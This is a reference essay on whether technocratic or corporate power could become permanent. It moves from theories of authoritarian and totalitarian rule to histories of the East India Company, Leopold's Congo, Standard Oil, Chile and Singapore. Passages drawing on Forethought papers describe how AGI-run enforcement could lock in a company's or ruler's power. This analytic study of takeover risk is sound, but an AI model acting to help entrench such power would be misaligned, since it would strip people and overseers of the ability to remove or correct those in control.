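# Technocratic authoritarianism, totalitarianism and lock-in: whether private technological power could become permanent

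## Rule by experts, by companies and by one person, and what lock-in means

Technocratic authoritarianism is unaccountable rule by experts or technology firms, who justify their power by competence and do not seek to control all of life. Totalitarianism does seek to control all of life, through an official ideology, a single mass movement, and terror or pervasive surveillance. Lock-in is an event that leaves a society with far fewer probable long-run futures, because those in power can keep things as they are and will do so. Political scientists developed the ideas of authoritarianism and totalitarianism while writing about Hitler, Stalin and Franco, and researchers on advanced artificial intelligence developed the current idea of lock-in. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether power held by technology companies or a small group of experts could become at least as hard to remove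 as a lasting dictatorship.

Although the historical record seems to favour those who doubt that lock-in is possible, two papers from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treat that record as a weak guide to the future. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after twelve years, as the obvious example of a regime that failed to last. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot. Death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions have all unsettled past regimes, and MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken every one of those forces. He also allows that the dominant power in such a world might be a company.

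Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. Two people who agree on every fact about a technology firm can still disagree about whether it is authoritarian, because one is thinking of Franco's Spain and the other of a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. The older meanings of these words are more exact than current usage suggests.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that totalitarian government has a nature of its own and doesn't just borrow its methods from older tyrannies. Bielenberg, in *Hannah Arendt on Ideology and Terror*, uses her text to explain the difference. A tyrant rules without law and uses terror as an instrument, but "terror is the essence of totalitarian domination". People who don't oppose him still have some freedom to act under a tyrant, and total terror removes it. Ideology supplies a reason to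 continue the terror when there is no opposition left to frighten.

*Non-Democratic Regimes*, Brooker's survey of these theories, describes the stages of terror in Arendt's theory. The secret police first destroy open and hidden resistance. Then they turn on "objective enemies", people who count as enemies under the ideology regardless of what they have done, such as Jews or members of a supposed enemy class. In the last stage they pick victims at random and try to erase every trace of them. The goal is to dominate each person in every sphere of life and, eventually, everyone on earth. Arendt thought only Germany from 1938 to 1945 and the Soviet Union after 1929 went this far, along with the Eastern European governments she regarded as extensions of the Soviet movement.

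Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski offered something closer to a checklist. In the second edition of *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy*, Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965) named six traits that occur together and support one another:

1. an elaborate ideology that promises a final, perfected state of society;
2. a single mass party, typically with one man at its head;
3. a system of terror, which the party or the secret police carry out;
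4. near-complete control of mass communication;
5. near-complete control of weapons;
6. central direction of the economy.

The list covers more regimes than Arendt counted as totalitarian, including Mussolini's Italy. But the economic trait fits the fascist regimes badly, as Friedrich and Brzezinski granted, because those regimes kept a form of private ownership. By their own count, which Brooker reports, four of the six traits that define totalitarianism have a technological dimension. *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship* (Friedrich and Brzezinski, 1969) described this form of rule as autocracy adapted to twentieth-century industrial society. On that view, a ruler's reach depends partly on the technology of the time and could change with it.

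Franco's Spain fitted neither democracy nor anything on that list, and in 1964 the political scientist Juan Linz proposed the category "authoritarian" to cover it. Linz and Stepan reprint his definition, which has four parts, in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*. An authoritarian regime has "limited, not responsible, political pluralism", meaning that some groups outside the government stay independent and keep some influence but do not answer to voters. It has no guiding ideology, only a characteristic mentality. It does little to mobilise the population. And a leader, or occasionally a small group, holds power within limits that are formally vague but in practice quite predictable. Because of that predictability, a person who learned the unwritten rules of Franco's Spain could mostly live by them, whereas the victims Arendt described were random.

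Both categories have since been challenged. Scholars and politicians applied "totalitarian" so freely, to communist opponents and even to regimes from before the twentieth century, that some political scientists wanted to drop the term. Brooker also describes later historical research that found even Hitler and Stalin had much less control over their subjects and officials than the theory required. Local Nazi leaders could make townspeople attend meetings and look enthusiastic, but everyone more or less understood that the enthusiasm was a pretence.

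"Authoritarian" has the opposite problem, since it fits almost every non-democracy. Linz and Stepan took ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 167 countries from 1978 to 1987 and set aside 42 steady democracies. Of the other 125, only nine had the worst possible score in every year. If those nine were the totalitarian ones, the remaining 116, or 93 per cent of all non-democracies, would be called authoritarian. Ratings of rights are a crude measure of terror in Arendt's sense, but the imbalance is so large that a better measure would hardly reduce it. Linz and Stepan therefore added two more types: post-totalitarian rule, in which the official party and ideology survive but people have largely stopped believing in them, and "sultanism", an extreme form of one-person rule.

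Even Franco's Spain, the founding case, is open to question. Most critics of "limited pluralism" had attacked it as a concept, so Domper Lasús and Ponce Alberca, in *Political Science, History, and Dictatorships*, tested it against Spanish society under the late Franco regime. Linz, in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, recalled that some of Franco's Spanish critics never gave up the word "totalitarian", perhaps because they felt it gave their opposition greater moral legitimacy. Critics of newer targets face the same temptation to use the word.

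### Technocracy, old and new

Technocracy is rule by people who claim authority from technical expertise rather than election, birth or conquest. In *The Despots of Silicon Valley*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, LaFrance (2024) traces it as a political ideology to a small group of scientists and engineers in New York after the First World War. They wanted a technological elite to replace representative democracy. The public preferred Roosevelt's New Deal and the movement failed, but President Eisenhower still warned in his 1961 farewell address that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

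Experts came much closer to governing in South America. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell coined the term "bureaucratic authoritarianism" for the regimes that followed the coups of 1964 in Brazil and 1966 in Argentina. *Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism Revisited* summarises the sequence he proposed, which began when governments that relied on workers and other popular groups could no longer meet those groups' demands and their coalitions collapsed. Technical specialists, who by then held important posts in ministries and private firms, blamed the crisis of growth on those groups' political activity and became the core of a coalition for a coup. The resulting military regimes shut the popular groups out of politics and pursued whatever would raise the economic indicators the specialists trusted. O'Donnell thought this set of indicators was biased.

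The economic programme explains why exclusion seemed necessary to the planners. In Brooker's account of the theory, they wanted to move from making consumer goods that replaced imports to making capital goods such as machinery. They expected the policies to cause hardship, so they thought the people who would suffer must not be able to vote the policies down or strike against them. The experts did not rule alone, since they needed officers to supply the force. O'Donnell also wrote, in *Reflections on the Patterns of Change in the Bureaucratic-Authoritarian State*, of a "mutual indispensability" between this kind of state, once it existed, and international capital. Chile's economists under General Pinochet were in a similar position.

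A government can employ experts without being a technocracy. Linz and Stepan note that in some authoritarian regimes people could reach high office through professional skill and open examinations, and that technical competence mattered increasingly in the ageing communist states. But the party in those states decided who received the training. An engineer in a Soviet-type ministry owed his post partly to competence, but the regime based its claim to rule on the party and its doctrine.

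LaFrance's essay applied the term to California's large technology companies. She argues that they have "a clear and coherent ideology" behind their greed and vanity, which she calls authoritarian technocracy. Its adherents, in her account, believe that technical progress is good in itself, that being able to build something is reason enough to build it, and above all that nobody should constrain their power. Her main example is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023 and which borrows openly from the Italian futurists. She also cites Mark Zuckerberg's early motto at Facebook, "Company over country".

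The label "technocrat" is awkward because it covers both experts and company owners. Andreessen's manifesto lists among its enemies "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", whose holders he considers unelected and unaccountable. LaFrance replies that this describes Andreessen and his peers very well. She may be right about the lack of accountability, but they are talking about different kinds of people. Eisenhower's scientific elite would have power because of its members' knowledge, whereas a founder who controls a company has power because of what he owns, and keeps it even when his technical knowledge is out of date. Calling both technocrats hides whether removing them would require challenging their expertise or their ownership.

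How much of "authoritarian" survives the move from states to firms? LaFrance herself concedes that the main dangers are not yet political "in the traditional sense". What she has in view is control over the rules and norms of the digital world, which she thinks can be as potent as political power. By 2025 Akbari and Murakami Wood, in *Towards a Critical Political Economy of Surveillance and Digital Authoritarianism*, were less reserved. They describe platform companies (firms such as Meta that run the services through which others communicate and trade) as authoritarian structures in their own right: open offices and free food on the surface, and underneath them ownership and rewards concentrated in very few hands. They see four ways in which such companies relate to states:

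- a company can be joined to a state, as in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or China;
- a company can offer itself as a new kind of government, as Zuckerberg proposed for Facebook in an open letter of 2017;
- its owners can use it to take over an existing government, through elections or something like a coup, and here they cite Elon Musk's place in Donald Trump's second administration;
- people can build a new platform to replace government altogether, as the founders of the "network state" project Praxis intend.

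Akbari and Murakami Wood also offer a test that helps to check their own claim. They count a system as authoritarian only if it combines authoritarian ideas, authoritarian practices (such as law and policy) and authoritarian infrastructure. The test is meant to separate systems in which people can still participate and resist from systems that prevent them from doing so. The label is at least arguable inside a platform, where users have no vote on the rules. It is much weaker for the country around the platform, however steep the firm's internal hierarchy, so long as the same users can sue the company, publish criticism of it and elect people who promise to break it up.

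The most recent label, "technofascism", goes further. In *Technofascism*, Coeckelbergh (2026) draws on the classic literature about fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism to argue that features of digital technologies, their governance and the surrounding politics mirror features of fascism. It is easier to show that two systems resemble each other than that they are the same. They can share methods of control but differ in whether anyone can vote the controllers out, and that difference matters most for permanence. Writers who agree that the companies are dangerous disagree about which historical system they resemble. LaFrance calls Andreessen's manifesto extremist but says it is not fascist. Akbari and Murakami Wood reject "technofeudalism", another popular name for the power of platforms, because they think it rests on a narrow reading of European and American history and misses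 how long capitalism has relied on dispossession.

### Who rules, and how far control reaches

Contrasting technocratic authoritarianism with totalitarianism confuses two questions, because "technocratic" describes who holds power while "totalitarian" describes how much of life that power tries to cover. Brooker makes nearly the same distinction between "who rules?" and "how do they rule?", and observes that a party dictatorship may be either totalitarian or authoritarian.

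How many people rule and how much they control vary independently. Rule by one person can be total, as it was under Stalin, or limited, as under Franco. Sultanism does not fit neatly into either category. Linz and Stepan class Haiti under the Duvaliers, the Philippines under Marcos and several other regimes as sultanistic. In such regimes private business and social life survive, but the ruler may intervene in any part of them on a whim, and he has no ideology for reorganising the whole. Total control may also outlast a single ruler. The Soviet Union passed to a collective leadership after Stalin died in 1953, and the theorist Leonard Schapiro, as Brooker reports, held that the essence of totalitarian rule remained without the dictator or the mass terror. MacAskill imagines a world dictatorship that would not be totalitarian, because its ruler could be certain that nobody would rebel and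 so would have no need to watch anyone.

Companies have so far governed with limited aims. The English East India Company was a company-state, meaning a private company with powers of government such as taxing, judging and waging war, but it mainly sought revenue. Akbari and Murakami Wood have to look to the future for a company with total reach, and they acknowledge that their example is speculative. It is Musk's planned colony on Mars, where a hostile environment would seem to justify complete surveillance.

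The table below covers only who rules. Its entries on one-person rule follow Linz and Stepan's account of sultanism, and its entries on rule by experts follow O'Donnell's account of Brazil.

| Who rules | Source of authority | Tools | Succession | Means of removal | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Personal command of the armed forces and of appointments | Fear, personal rewards, posts for family and friends | Often a relative; otherwise a struggle among followers | Coup, revolt, invasion, death | Haiti under the Duvaliers |
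| A body of experts | A claim to technical competence, with soldiers behind it | Economic policy, control of ministries, exclusion of popular groups from politics | Appointment by colleagues or by the officers who protect them | Loss of military backing, poor results, a return to elections | Brazil after the coup of 1964 |
| A company | Ownership, contracts, sometimes a charter from a state | Control of services, data and money; for a company-state, also courts and troops | The board or the controlling owner picks a successor | Loss of customers, rivals, creditors, courts, new laws, loss of the charter | The East India Company in India |

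Succession often troubles dictators, but it is routine for a company, which has no natural lifespan and whose law and customs provide for replacing the person at the top. However, a company normally operates within a legal system controlled by others, and most of the ways to remove it come from that system. A dictator has already captured the courts and the legislature. To be as secure, a company would have to capture them, make them harmless or do without them.

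### What lock-in means

A regime can last for a long time without locking anything in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if an informed observer would have been notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, but afterwards would give real probability to only a much smaller set of possibilities.

Suppose that ten forms of government each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and that after some event two of them share 95 per cent of the probability. The event is a lock-in by this test, even if those two forms then alternate for ever. A dictator's forty-year rule is not a lock-in, however much harm it does, if all ten forms are as likely after his death as they were before his rise. The probabilities are meant to be those of an observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions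 of civilisations like ours, but still cannot foresee chance events such as the weather. No such observer exists, so in practice people have to argue about what one would predict.

The philosopher Toby Ord had offered a simpler definition in *The Precipice* (2020), in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not adopt it because it requires saying who is unable to make the change. For example, AI systems built to dislike some reform might have every means of carrying it out and never do so. It is unclear whether the reform would be impossible for them, but one can at least estimate how probable it is.

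The same three admit that their test does not distinguish a rash ruler who fixes his present opinions in place from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Both would count as locked in, though most people would fear only the first. The test also covers events in which nobody rules, most obviously human extinction. The narrower sense of lock-in, in which people in power shrink the possibilities and keep them that way, is more useful for questions about companies and dictators.

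MacAskill regards this as the best definition available but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests that nobody can change course, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could do so at any time and "it's just that they won't". A small present-day example is a founder with a controlling block of shares, who could give up control tomorrow, though his employees and users would be foolish to plan on it. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and changes how good or bad we should expect the far future to be. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of path-dependence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". "Lock-in"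 has nevertheless remained the usual term, and it does little harm if readers remember that it is a matter of degree.

Economists had earlier used "lock-in" for something milder. Paul David, writing about the QWERTY keyboard in the 1980s, and W. Brian Arthur, in his models of competing technologies, showed how a small early lead can settle a market. Typists learn the layout that the machines have, manufacturers build the layout that typists know, and each new user makes it harder for the next to choose differently. No one has to intend the result. Something similar happens to buyers when their records, software and staff training all fit one supplier and moving to another would be slow and expensive. This gives the supplier a strong bargaining position, but it doesn't let the supplier govern anyone, and a new technology may make the old standard irrelevant within a few years.

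### Dependence, entrenchment and lock-in

Much confusion about technology companies comes from mixing up the economists' sense of lock-in with the one in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. We can keep the two separate by distinguishing three degrees of power. In dependence, users or governments could leave a supplier, but only with great difficulty or expense. In entrenchment, those in power can defeat the ordinary means of removing them. In lock-in, as defined above, far fewer long-run outcomes remain probable because those in power can and will keep things as they are.

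A company moves from dependence to entrenchment when the remedies in the last row of the table stop working, which becomes visible when someone tries one and it fails. For example, a government cancels a contract but has to restore it because no one else can provide the service in time, or a court orders a break-up and nobody carries it out. Another example is owners placing themselves or their allies in the offices that are supposed to regulate them, which is the takeover of government in Akbari and Murakami Wood's list. Size, profit and unpopularity are not signs of entrenchment, and neither is a high cost of switching on its own.

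In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then quickly reinstated him. LaFrance recounts how Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wished to follow him. She concludes that scale and profit beat safety and public accountability. The episode does show that a body with the formal power to remove a leader may be unable to use it. But although Altman proved hard to remove from OpenAI, the company's own position within the United States was never at stake. The board was defeated because employees and investors were free to go elsewhere, a freedom that an entrenched company would want to abolish.

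The step from entrenchment to lock-in is much larger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what has unsettled states in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological and social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within. An entrenched company would face similar threats. Foreign governments and competitors would remain, a successor might reverse the founder's policy, a new invention could make the company's product worthless, and its own staff could refuse to work. To reach lock-in, its leaders would have to deal with all of these threats for as long as the company was to hold power, perhaps by handing enforcement to institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

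Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to become secure for twenty more, and then for forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive moment for a company could come while it was merely entrenched, before anyone had built the means of holding power permanently. Even a company that no one could dislodge in one country would still share that country's fate, so its hold could become permanent only if the country came to dominate the others or could keep its share of world power indefinitely.

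## How companies and expert-led regimes gained governing power and lost it

Merchants and economists have both governed countries, and most of them later lost that power. Their histories are the closest we have to a test of whether such power can last. In each case it matters how the rulers got their power, what it rested on, who tried to take it away and how long that took. The English East India Company ruled far more people than any other firm has. Writers on technology companies often refer to it, and a column in the Daily Sabah likens SpaceX to a new East India Company.

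### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Later charters gave it the right to raise its own troops (1661), govern Bombay (1669) and mint coins (1677). Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces these powers through the charters and the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders. The Crown granted them partly because the voyage to India took about five months. Ministers could not run a fort or bargain with a prince from that distance, and the merchants were willing to do both at their own expense.

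Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) shows that the East India Company was collecting taxes, managing public health, waging war and founding colonies well before the 1750s, when historians had long said it changed from a trader into a ruler almost by accident. The directors' letters support Stern's account. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue mattered as much as trade, because it would "make us a nation in India". They also instructed their staff to obtain grants from India's Mughal rulers in the Company's name, not the English nation's, which kept the English government at a distance.

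In London the Company had to claim less authority for itself. In 1682 it sued an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, and at the trial of 1683–84 his lawyers complained that its powers made it a sort of republic. The Company won, but the judgment rested on the King's power over trade, war and peace. Its monopoly therefore depended on a grant from the Crown, a point Parliament returned to ninety years later.

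The large conquests began in Bengal. In 1756 its ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the town in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June, with about 3,000 men against some 50,000. Clive won because Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, had agreed to change sides and because leading bankers in Bengal supported the plot. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy 2010) quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Mir Jafar became nawab. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes from Bengal's roughly ten million people, twice the population of England.

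Every Indian power of the time was trying to raise taxes to pay soldiers and to use soldiers to capture more tax revenue. Roy attributes the Company's success, and the ruin of nearly everyone else, partly to geography, since land on the Ganges floodplain could yield perhaps four times as much as the dry interior. But earlier rulers of Bengal had the same land, so he gives as much weight to how each side dealt with the intermediaries between the treasury and the peasants. The Company's rivals paid their commanders with land and the right to tax it, which left the rivals with less to tax after every war. The Company made landholdings saleable and auctioned the estates of landlords who fell behind on their taxes.

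The two methods led to very different revenues. The revenues of the Peshwa, who headed the Maratha states of western India, fell from £4 million in 1765 to £1.6 million before the Company took his territory. British India's revenue rose from about £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800, £13 million in 1818 and £21 million in 1853. Roy assembled these figures from sources of uneven quality, and some are close to guesses, but plausible errors would not change the overall contrast.

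Most of the money went to the army, which took 81 per cent of revenue in 1796–97. The Company's three armies, in Bengal, Madras and Bombay, grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*. Roy gives a similar figure of 153,000 for 1808. Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company* reports that the total eventually passed 250,000. Nearly all of these soldiers were Indians, called sepoys, who served under European officers. According to the National Army Museum, good pay, pensions, land grants and an honoured status attracted them. The Company also raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India, so it conquered India largely with Indian soldiers and Indian credit.

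In 1767, Parliament first asked who owned Bengal. The East India Company avoided an answer by agreeing to pay the state £400,000 a year, but within three years it could not afford the payments. Corruption, wars and the loss of its American tea sales to Dutch smugglers had left it needing a rescue. Lord North's government offered £1.5 million in exchange for a governor-general appointed by Parliament. The directors protested that the bill would "annihilate at once the powers of the East India Company", and at one point said they would rather refuse the money. The Act of 1773 was milder than they feared. The Company had friends in Parliament, and North chose not to settle who owned Bengal or interfere with the Company's monopoly, which was the main way Indian wealth reached Britain.

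Parliament then tried and failed to have one official dismissed. In June 1782 it called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, over the imprisonment of the raja of Benares. The directors agreed in August but reversed themselves in October, saying he was needed during the war. This was entrenchment in the sense of the previous section, because an ordinary means of removal had failed. Distance helped the Company, since a letter and its reply took ten months, long enough for a governor to start a war and make peace.

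Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further by setting six commissioners over the directors, giving the British government the final word and forbidding the Company to pursue conquest. The ban failed. The Company fought Mysore twice more before 1800, later defeated the Marathas and the Sikhs, and had well over twice as much revenue in 1853 as in 1800. Hastings resigned and came home in 1785. The House of Commons impeached him, with Edmund Burke leading the case, but the House of Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. Ministers did, however, keep the power to overrule the directors through the commissioners for as long as the Company governed.

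The usual explanation for why Parliament turned against an arrangement it had long tolerated is misrule. Srivastava adds that after Plassey the Company's leaders began to claim sovereignty as a right of their own, which the Crown had not lent them and could not recall. Hastings's argument that his powers in Benares came from Mughal law, not an Act of Parliament, supports this. Her count of how often directors discussed the Company's rights at meetings is less convincing, because it peaks in 1773, when they faced a hostile bill and would have talked about their rights whatever they believed about sovereignty.

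Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its China monopoly in 1833, when the Company stopped trading altogether. The Company still governed India for another 25 years because by then it lived on Indian taxes, which also paid its shareholders a fixed dividend of 10.5 per cent. But its directors had been losing their independence since the 1770s, and Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* calls the Company a shadow of its former self by 1853. In that year Parliament let it keep India only in trust for the Queen, until Parliament decided otherwise.

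A revolt by the Company's own soldiers prompted that decision. On 10 May 1857 sepoys mutinied at Meerut, and within a couple of months the revolt had spread to Delhi and Lucknow. The *Indian Army* article describes grievances that had built up over years: promotion by seniority, dangerous expeditions abroad without better pay, and a fear that British rule threatened caste and religion. Landholders who had lost out under new tax settlements joined the sepoys and led them. British forces put down the revolt, which was the most direct attempt to end Company rule, but the Company still lost India.

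The UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, of 2 August 1858, transferred the East India Company's territories, taxes and powers to the Queen, but much else stayed the same. The Company's directors elected seven of the fifteen members of the new Council of India from among current and former directors. The Company's London staff became the staff of the new Secretary of State, and officials in India kept their existing powers to make appointments. Indian taxpayers paid each councillor's salary of £1,200 a year, but the Act gave Indians no vote.

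The transfer came 101 years after Plassey and 91 years after Parliament's first inquiry. Parliament succeeded because it controlled things the Company needed, above all its charter and, in 1773, its rescue. Geography also helped Parliament, because the directors and shareholders lived in London while their army was on the other side of the world. In the early 1800s Parliament complained that a body like the Company would endanger the stability of the state if its wealth were not so far away.

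### The Congo Free State

Leopold II of Belgium obtained the Congo by persuading the other European powers that he meant to end the slave trade there. Britain, France and Germany accepted his claim partly to avoid fighting one another over the region. From 1885 the Congo Free State was his personal colony, and he ruled it as an absolute monarch, without the parliament that limited his power in Belgium.

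Leopold had few officials and little money, so he used companies. Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how he declared the land and its raw materials state property in 1891 and 1892, then leased large areas to private firms. The two largest rubber concessions, Abir and Anversoise, had contracts for 30 and 50 years, and Leopold held a majority stake in both. The companies set each man a quota of about four kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight and enforced it with their own militias. A single post might have 25 to 80 riflemen, with 65 to 100 more sentries in the villages around it. These men took hostages, flogged and killed people, and had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used. Chiefs who resisted went to prison or died, and outsiders took their places. Historians have estimated that ten million people, about half the population, died between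 1880 and 1920, but nobody took a census at the start, so the figure is very uncertain.

Belgium had an early chance to end this. In 1890 it had lent Leopold money in exchange for an option to annex the colony ten years later, but it let the option pass. Pressure then came from abroad, as missionaries published accounts of the atrocities, the journalist E. D. Morel organised a campaign in Britain, and the British consul Roger Casement collected testimony in the Congo. Abir and Anversoise left in 1906, after only fourteen years. Lowes and Montero give two reasons, the outcry in Europe and the near exhaustion of the wild rubber. It is hard to say how much the outcry would have achieved if the rubber had lasted. Belgium annexed the colony in 1908, took on its debts and granted Leopold a further 50 million francs as a mark of gratitude.

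*After Red Rubber*, a study of the Congo's forested Aruwimi District between 1908 and 1914, found that violence by concession companies and ruthless military repression continued under the new government, although Belgian officials announced a break with the past. In April 1910, a public servant was massacring villagers who had refused to collect wild rubber, three days before King Albert opened a colonial exhibition with a speech on the new era of civilisation. The Congolese had no part in choosing their government until 1960.

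Some effects have outlasted all of these governments. The borders of the two concessions followed river basins that Europeans had barely mapped, so villages just inside and just outside should have been similar beforehand. Lowes and Montero compared them using national surveys from 2007 and 2014, and found that people inside the old borders had less schooling, less wealth and worse health. They also asked 520 people in Gemena, a town near one of the borders, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. This second result relies on reports from migrants and their descendants in one town, but it fits the history, since the companies had installed compliant chiefs whose families then kept the office. The companies' rule lasted fourteen years and still affects who governs those villages a century later,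 although nobody planned this.

### Pullman and Standard Oil

American courts dealt with two powerful companies much faster. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers south of Chicago in the early 1880s. His company owned the houses, shops, library and church building, and it could evict tenants at short notice. During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. The workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across the country refused to handle Pullman cars.

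Public authorities helped the company at first. A federal court issued an injunction against the strike leaders, President Cleveland sent troops, and the strike collapsed in July. But Illinois sued the company, arguing that a business chartered to make and run railway cars had no authority to own a town. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed in 1898 and ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing, which took roughly another decade. Pullman's political hold had always been weak, because Chicago had annexed the area in 1889 and his tenants voted in elections he did not run.

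Standard Oil did not govern anyone, but it was much better at surviving lawsuits. John D. Rockefeller's firm controlled around 90 per cent of American oil refining by about 1880, helped by secret discounts from the railways, and from 1882 a board of trustees held the shares of its many companies. Ohio sued in 1890, and in 1892 its supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust. The trustees formally dissolved the trust but kept running the business together. In 1899 they put it under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favourable. This too was entrenchment by the test used for the Company and Hastings, because the same people stayed in charge despite a court order.

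Standard Oil could evade one state's laws by moving to another, but it could not move out of the United States. The federal government sued in 1906 under the Sherman Antitrust Act, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke the company into 34 companies. By then, competition had already reduced its share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received shares in all the new companies, and he became richer as their prices rose. The case shows that courts can break up a company, but it is poor evidence that they can take power away from its owners, who kept nearly everything except unified control.

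### Chile's economists and the constitution they left behind

The Chicago Boys were Chilean economists, many of whom had studied at the University of Chicago under a 1950s exchange agreement with the Catholic University in Santiago. Before the coup of September 1973, a group of them wrote a thick free-market programme known as "the brick". General Pinochet's officers had no economic plan. In 1975, with inflation still above 300 per cent a year, Pinochet gave the economists the main ministries, and they cut public spending sharply, lowered tariffs and sold state firms. They could do this because the soldiers had closed Congress and crushed the unions, as in O'Donnell's account of Brazil and Argentina.

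The military rulers could also dismiss these economists. Sergio de Castro, the best known of the group, lost the finance ministry in April 1982 as the economy entered a crisis that cut output by about 14 per cent. In 1983 the government had to take over several large banks. By 1985 another market economist, Hernán Büchi, headed the ministry. The experts' policies lasted longer than their jobs, but Pinochet decided when they held office and when their policies were followed.

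The regime's most lasting work was the constitution of 1980, designed mainly by the lawyer Jaime Guzmán. Pinochet's government had it approved in a plebiscite held without an electoral register. The constitution gave him eight more years as president and provided for a second plebiscite, in which voters could accept or reject a single candidate chosen by the military. That vote took place on 5 October 1988, with a register and with opposition observers running their own count. Pinochet was the candidate, and he lost by 56 per cent to 44. Before the government admitted defeat, the head of the air force told reporters that the opposition had won. The other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers. An elected president took office in March 1990.

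He governed under Pinochet's rules. Nine senators were appointed. The president could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet himself commanded the army until 1998. Each electoral district elected two members, so the second-placed list usually won one of the two seats even with far fewer votes. Changes to important laws needed more than a simple majority, so the right could block reforms to these rules. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats or restore the president's power over the commanders until 2005, and it did not change the voting system until 2015. The old regime's rules therefore limited elected governments for fifteen to twenty-five years after it lost power.

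After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters asked for a new constitution. An elected convention with a left-wing majority wrote one, and 62 per cent rejected it in September 2022. A second elected body, with a right-wing majority, wrote another, and about 56 per cent rejected it in December 2023. The constitution of 1980 therefore remains in force, much amended, but Pinochet's veto no longer explains why. Voters were free to accept either replacement and preferred the existing text to each, so its survival is more like that of the QWERTY keyboard than that of a dictator. Congress had also made the text easier to amend in 2022 by lowering the threshold to four-sevenths.

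### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) won Singapore's 1959 election and has governed ever since. It bases its claim to rule on competence more openly than almost any other party. It recruits ministers from among scholarship winners, senior officials and military officers, and pays them salaries meant to compete with top private-sector pay. It can also point to Singapore's rise from a poor port to one of the richest countries in the world.

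The PAP has always relied on more than its record in government. In February 1963 the authorities detained more than a hundred left-wing politicians and activists without trial, and the party's strongest rival never recovered. PAP leaders later won defamation suits that ruined some of their critics, and the government tightly controls the press. Since 1988 many seats, and since 1991 most of them, have been in constituencies where candidates run in teams that win or lose together, which puts small parties at a disadvantage. In May 2025 the PAP won 87 of the 97 elected seats with 66 per cent of the vote.

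Singapore's People's Action Party has managed succession well. Goh Chok Tong succeeded Lee Kuan Yew in 1990, Lee's son took over in 2004, and Lawrence Wong followed in 2024, each time without a struggle that threatened the party. A party that trains and selects its leaders over decades handles succession more like a well-run company than a personalist dictatorship.

It is hard to establish whether the PAP is entrenched. Voting is secret, the count is generally regarded as honest, and opposition candidates do win seats. But the party's lowest share of the vote since independence in 1965 was 60 per cent, in 2011, so nobody has seen what it would do after losing. It may have stayed in power because voters like what they get, because it has spent decades weakening the alternatives, or, most likely, both. Its 67 years in office are consistent with either explanation. If it lost an election and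 left office, that would show that voters had been able to remove it.

### Whether states always win in the end

People who doubt that corporate power could become permanent often argue that states always win in the end. The dates of the first attempts below are partly a matter of judgement, but the intervals differ so much that an error of a few years would not change the comparison.

| Ruler or company | First serious attempt to remove it or limit its power | Loss of power | Years between | Who held the power next |
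|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Parliament's inquiry, 1767 | 1858 | 91 | The British Crown |
| Leopold II in the Congo | Casement's investigation, 1903 | 1908 | 5 | The Belgian government |
| Pullman's company town | The strike of 1894 | 1898 | 4 | Home buyers and the city of Chicago |
| Standard Oil | Ohio's lawsuit, 1890 | 1911 | 21 | The same shareholders, through 34 companies |
| Pinochet and his economists | The protests of 1983 | 1990 | 7 | Elected governments under the regime's constitution |
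| People's Action Party | Elections since 1959 | Still in office | – | – |

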